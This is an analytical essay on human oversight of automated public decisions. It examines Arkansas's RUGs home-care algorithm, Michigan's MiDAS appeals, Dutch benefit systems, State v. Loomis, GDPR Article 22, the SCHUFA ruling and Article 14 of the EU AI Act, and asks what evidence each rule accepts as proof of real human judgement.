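Michigan's investigators could decide some cases, but Arkansas took away its nurses' power to decide how much home care people received. The state's Medicaid programme pays aides to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing and eating. Until 2016, the nurse who assessed each person set the weekly hours using her own judgement. The Department of Human Services then adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the algorithm used the answers to assign the person to a group, which determined the hours.

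Lecher (2018), in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. In another case, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. An experienced nurse would be unlikely to conclude that this person needed less help, but nurses could no longer change the system's results, so it had no override rate.

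The courts objected to the department's procedures. In 2016, a federal judge found that its notices didn't adequately explain why it was cutting people's hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using RUGs on the plaintiffs, because it had probably not given the public proper notice of the new rule. In 2018, a trial judge barred the system until the department adopted it lawfully. None of these rulings required the state to restore the nurses' discretion. The department could have met the courts' objections by publishing the algorithm, inviting comments and explaining every cut, while still limiting nurses to filling in the form.

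### Why an appeal may not help

Michigan offered claimants five stages of appeal: the agency itself, an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeals commission and the courts. The Sixth Circuit gave weight to these stages when it granted the supervisors immunity. Yet only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total, were resolved through appeals. Claimants didn't appeal in the other 62,784.

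Many people didn't know there was anything to appeal. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old and often put its questionnaires and findings in claimants' online accounts. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in *Bauserman*, had stopped opening his because he no longer received benefits. He missed the deadline, and the agency took his tax refunds before it reconsidered and decided in his favour. Some claimants had agreed to check their accounts, so the fault wasn't always the agency's alone. But the agency knew that letters to Mendyk kept coming back undelivered.

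A claimant who does receive the letter needs to know which rule produced the decision. A notice that says she "intentionally misled" the agency gives her no reason to suspect that the agency averaged her wages. If the notice said "we assumed you earned $500 in each of these 13 weeks", she could send her payslips.

Dutch law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but expert systems have often omitted the reasons. Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, checked 200 decisions from a housing-benefit system that handled three-quarters of applications without human involvement. None had an error of content. But in 16 of them, the standard paragraphs skipped steps of the reasoning and made the grounds incomprehensible, so the applicants could not have checked the calculation.

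Groothuis also examined 30 decisions that caseworkers had made with MR-ABW, one of the MR-systems that Dutch municipalities had adopted. She found 25 errors, though 30 decisions from one municipality are too few for a reliable error rate. Only one of the errors concerned a task the program fully supported. The law required caseworkers to consider a person's circumstances when they imposed a sanction. The program drafted the sanction but gave no help with the circumstances, and the caseworkers skipped that step. An appeal officer who read only the draft would have no sign that anything was missing.

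Some Dutch cities now keep public registers of algorithms, which may help lawyers and ombudsmen more than claimants. De Troya and colleagues asked city staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen to map the welfare program Avola from its register entry. They identified the inability to contest wrong decisions as a hazard that the entry alone would not have revealed.

The next reviewer usually sees the same output as the first. An officer who sees an average wage of $500 in the file will reach the agency's conclusion again unless he asks the employer for weekly records. Appeals work better when somebody adds evidence. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of all cases, including those that didn't involve fraud. The agency pointed out that hearings often brought out facts it hadn't had.

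### Citron on procedure and Elish on blame

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software blurs the distinction American law draws between making rules and deciding individual cases. An agency that makes a rule has to publish it and invite comments, while one that decides a person's case has to give her notice and a hearing. In Citron's account, programmers can change a policy without public comment when they translate it into code, and the code then decides thousands of cases without a proper hearing in any of them. In Colorado's benefits system, programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

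Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the rules they applied in each case, and that agencies teach hearing officers about automation bias. An officer who relied on a computer's decision would have to explain in detail why. Citron also wanted agencies to test their software and not to automate decisions that call for discretion.

The obvious objection is cost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh a person's interest and the risk of error against the burden that extra procedure places on the government. An expert witness on software in every dispute over a few hundred dollars would fail that test. Citron answered that finding a faulty rule is worth the one-time cost because correcting it helps everyone the rule affects. This argument is persuasive for a rule such as wage averaging, which accounted for thousands of Michigan's reversals, but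 less so for a wrong entry in one person's file.

Detailed explanations can also become standard text, as they can in a claims office. An audit trail helps only if someone reads it. MiDAS recorded which steps were automatic, but people outside the agency learned only through a lawsuit that Mendyk's cases had closed within seconds at night.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the system, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A caseworker whose name appears under a decision dictated by logic trees is in a similar position.

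In Michigan, though, the plaintiffs sued the agency, its senior staff and its contractors. The state paid the settlement, and the two supervisors who remained in the federal case had immunity. The law often shields front-line officials from damages in this way. Elish's account may fit discipline and public criticism better than it fits who pays. Nor can a few notable accidents show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

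The idea could also excuse people who did have control. An examiner who could have phoned the claimant but didn't bother shares responsibility with the manager who gave her too many cases. Before assigning blame, an investigator should establish what the examiner knew, what she had authority to change and how long she had to do it.

### State v. Loomis

A judge has more freedom to reject a recommendation than almost any caseworker. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that freedom in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned his high risk before sentencing him to six years in prison.

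Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS scores because the company kept its method secret, that a tool based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that it was wrong to use his sex in the scoring. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, and that the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the tool. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

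The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required any report containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

A judge must be free to disagree with the system for review to be real, but that freedom doesn't show that she used it. A judge who has seen "high risk" can sincerely write down independent reasons that she would have found less convincing without that label, and she can't know what sentence she would otherwise have passed. Written warnings also seem to be weak protection. In *Check the box!*, a warning made people read more but didn't significantly improve their choices. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with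 the result but complained that the court couldn't get clear answers about how COMPAS worked.

The court's confidence in judges may still be justified. American judges often depart from risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on sentencing and pretrial decisions. But that evidence comes from comparing many decisions, and Loomis had no way to apply it to his own case.

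### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", without human involvement, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The article covers systems based on fixed rules as well as machine learning.

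The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, since an office might have a clerk approve each result. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines finalized in 2018, saying that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An examiner who had to follow MiDAS's logic trees would probably fail this test, even if she read every file.

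In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, which estimates the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't done the calculation.

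The ruling makes it harder for the maker of a score to leave all responsibility with its customers. It is less clear how strongly someone has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This argument relies on a low override rate, which could reflect either careful agreement or deference. A bank that wanted to prove its loan officers were careful could have them decide a sample of applications without seeing the score.

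### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the first major law to name automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

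The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and helping judges apply the law to facts. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not valuing injury claims.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind a benefits office or a court. Systems that public authorities are already using when the duties start to apply have until August 2030. The dates have already moved once, so an office should check the current text before planning around them.

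Many programs in benefit offices may fall outside the Act, because it covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their output. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined "to automatically execute operations". But it includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give early medical expert systems as an example of AI, because those systems drew conclusions about a patient from rules that encoded doctors' knowledge. The guidelines exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

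A system whose rules were all written by people can therefore count as AI. A program that multiplies a benefit rate by the number of children is almost certainly outside the Act, while one with a knowledge base and an inference engine that chains rules together is probably inside it. MiDAS's logic trees and Colossus would be hard cases. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Dutch city that uses Avola, a rule engine, already lists it as high risk in its public register.

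This boundary makes little sense as protection against automation bias. A caseworker can defer to a simple rule as readily as to a complex one, and perhaps more readily if she believes it only implements the law. The GDPR avoids this problem because Article 22 does not depend on how the software reaches its result.

### What each rule accepts as proof

Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 recommendations a month and its caseworkers change ten. An official would need different evidence under each rule to show that the caseworkers exercise real judgement.

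| Rule | Evidence of human judgement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's law after MiDAS | The finding rests on more than a discrepancy the computer identified | Staff follow the same faulty rules |
| Arkansas rulings | None; the state must announce the rule and explain its cuts | The nurse has no power to change the hours |
| *Loomis* | The judge was free to disagree and gave independent reasons | The score influenced the reasons |
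| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | A competent person with authority considered all the relevant data | The file records a review that nobody carried out |
| *SCHUFA* | The person who made the final decision didn't draw strongly on the score | Nobody has said how much reliance is too much |
| AI Act Article 14 | The design lets a person understand, question and reverse the output | The person never does so |

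The ten changes would matter little under Article 14, which mainly concerns what the system allows people to do. So few changes would look bad under *SCHUFA*, because 99 percent agreement suggests strong reliance on the program, although the program may simply be right that often. Under *Loomis*, the total wouldn't matter, because a court would look at the reasons in one case.

None of these rules requires the office to test whether its caseworkers notice mistakes, a gap Green also found in most policies on human oversight. The GDPR guidelines come closest, since an auditor can check whether a caseworker opened the records and had the power to change the result. If the office also had caseworkers record their own conclusions before seeing the program's, and kept the results of its seeded errors, it would have evidence of judgement that didn't depend on how often they disagreed with the program.
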